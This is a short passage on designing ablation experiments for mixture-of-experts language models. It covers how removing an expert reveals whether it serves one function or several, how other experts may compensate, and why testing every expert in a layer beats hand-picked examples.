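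If the outputs are similar and removing the expert damages the same kind of prediction for every trigger, the expert has one function that applies to many topics. If the outputs differ and each trigger has its own pattern of damage, the expert has several functions, and the experimenter could then check whether separate neurons perform them, as in the two-neuron example.

If removal does no more damage than the control, other experts may be compensating. The experimenter would then have to remove groups of experts along a path before concluding that the choice doesn't matter. Repeating the test on every expert in a few layers would show how common each result is, which the hand-picked examples in these studies can't show.
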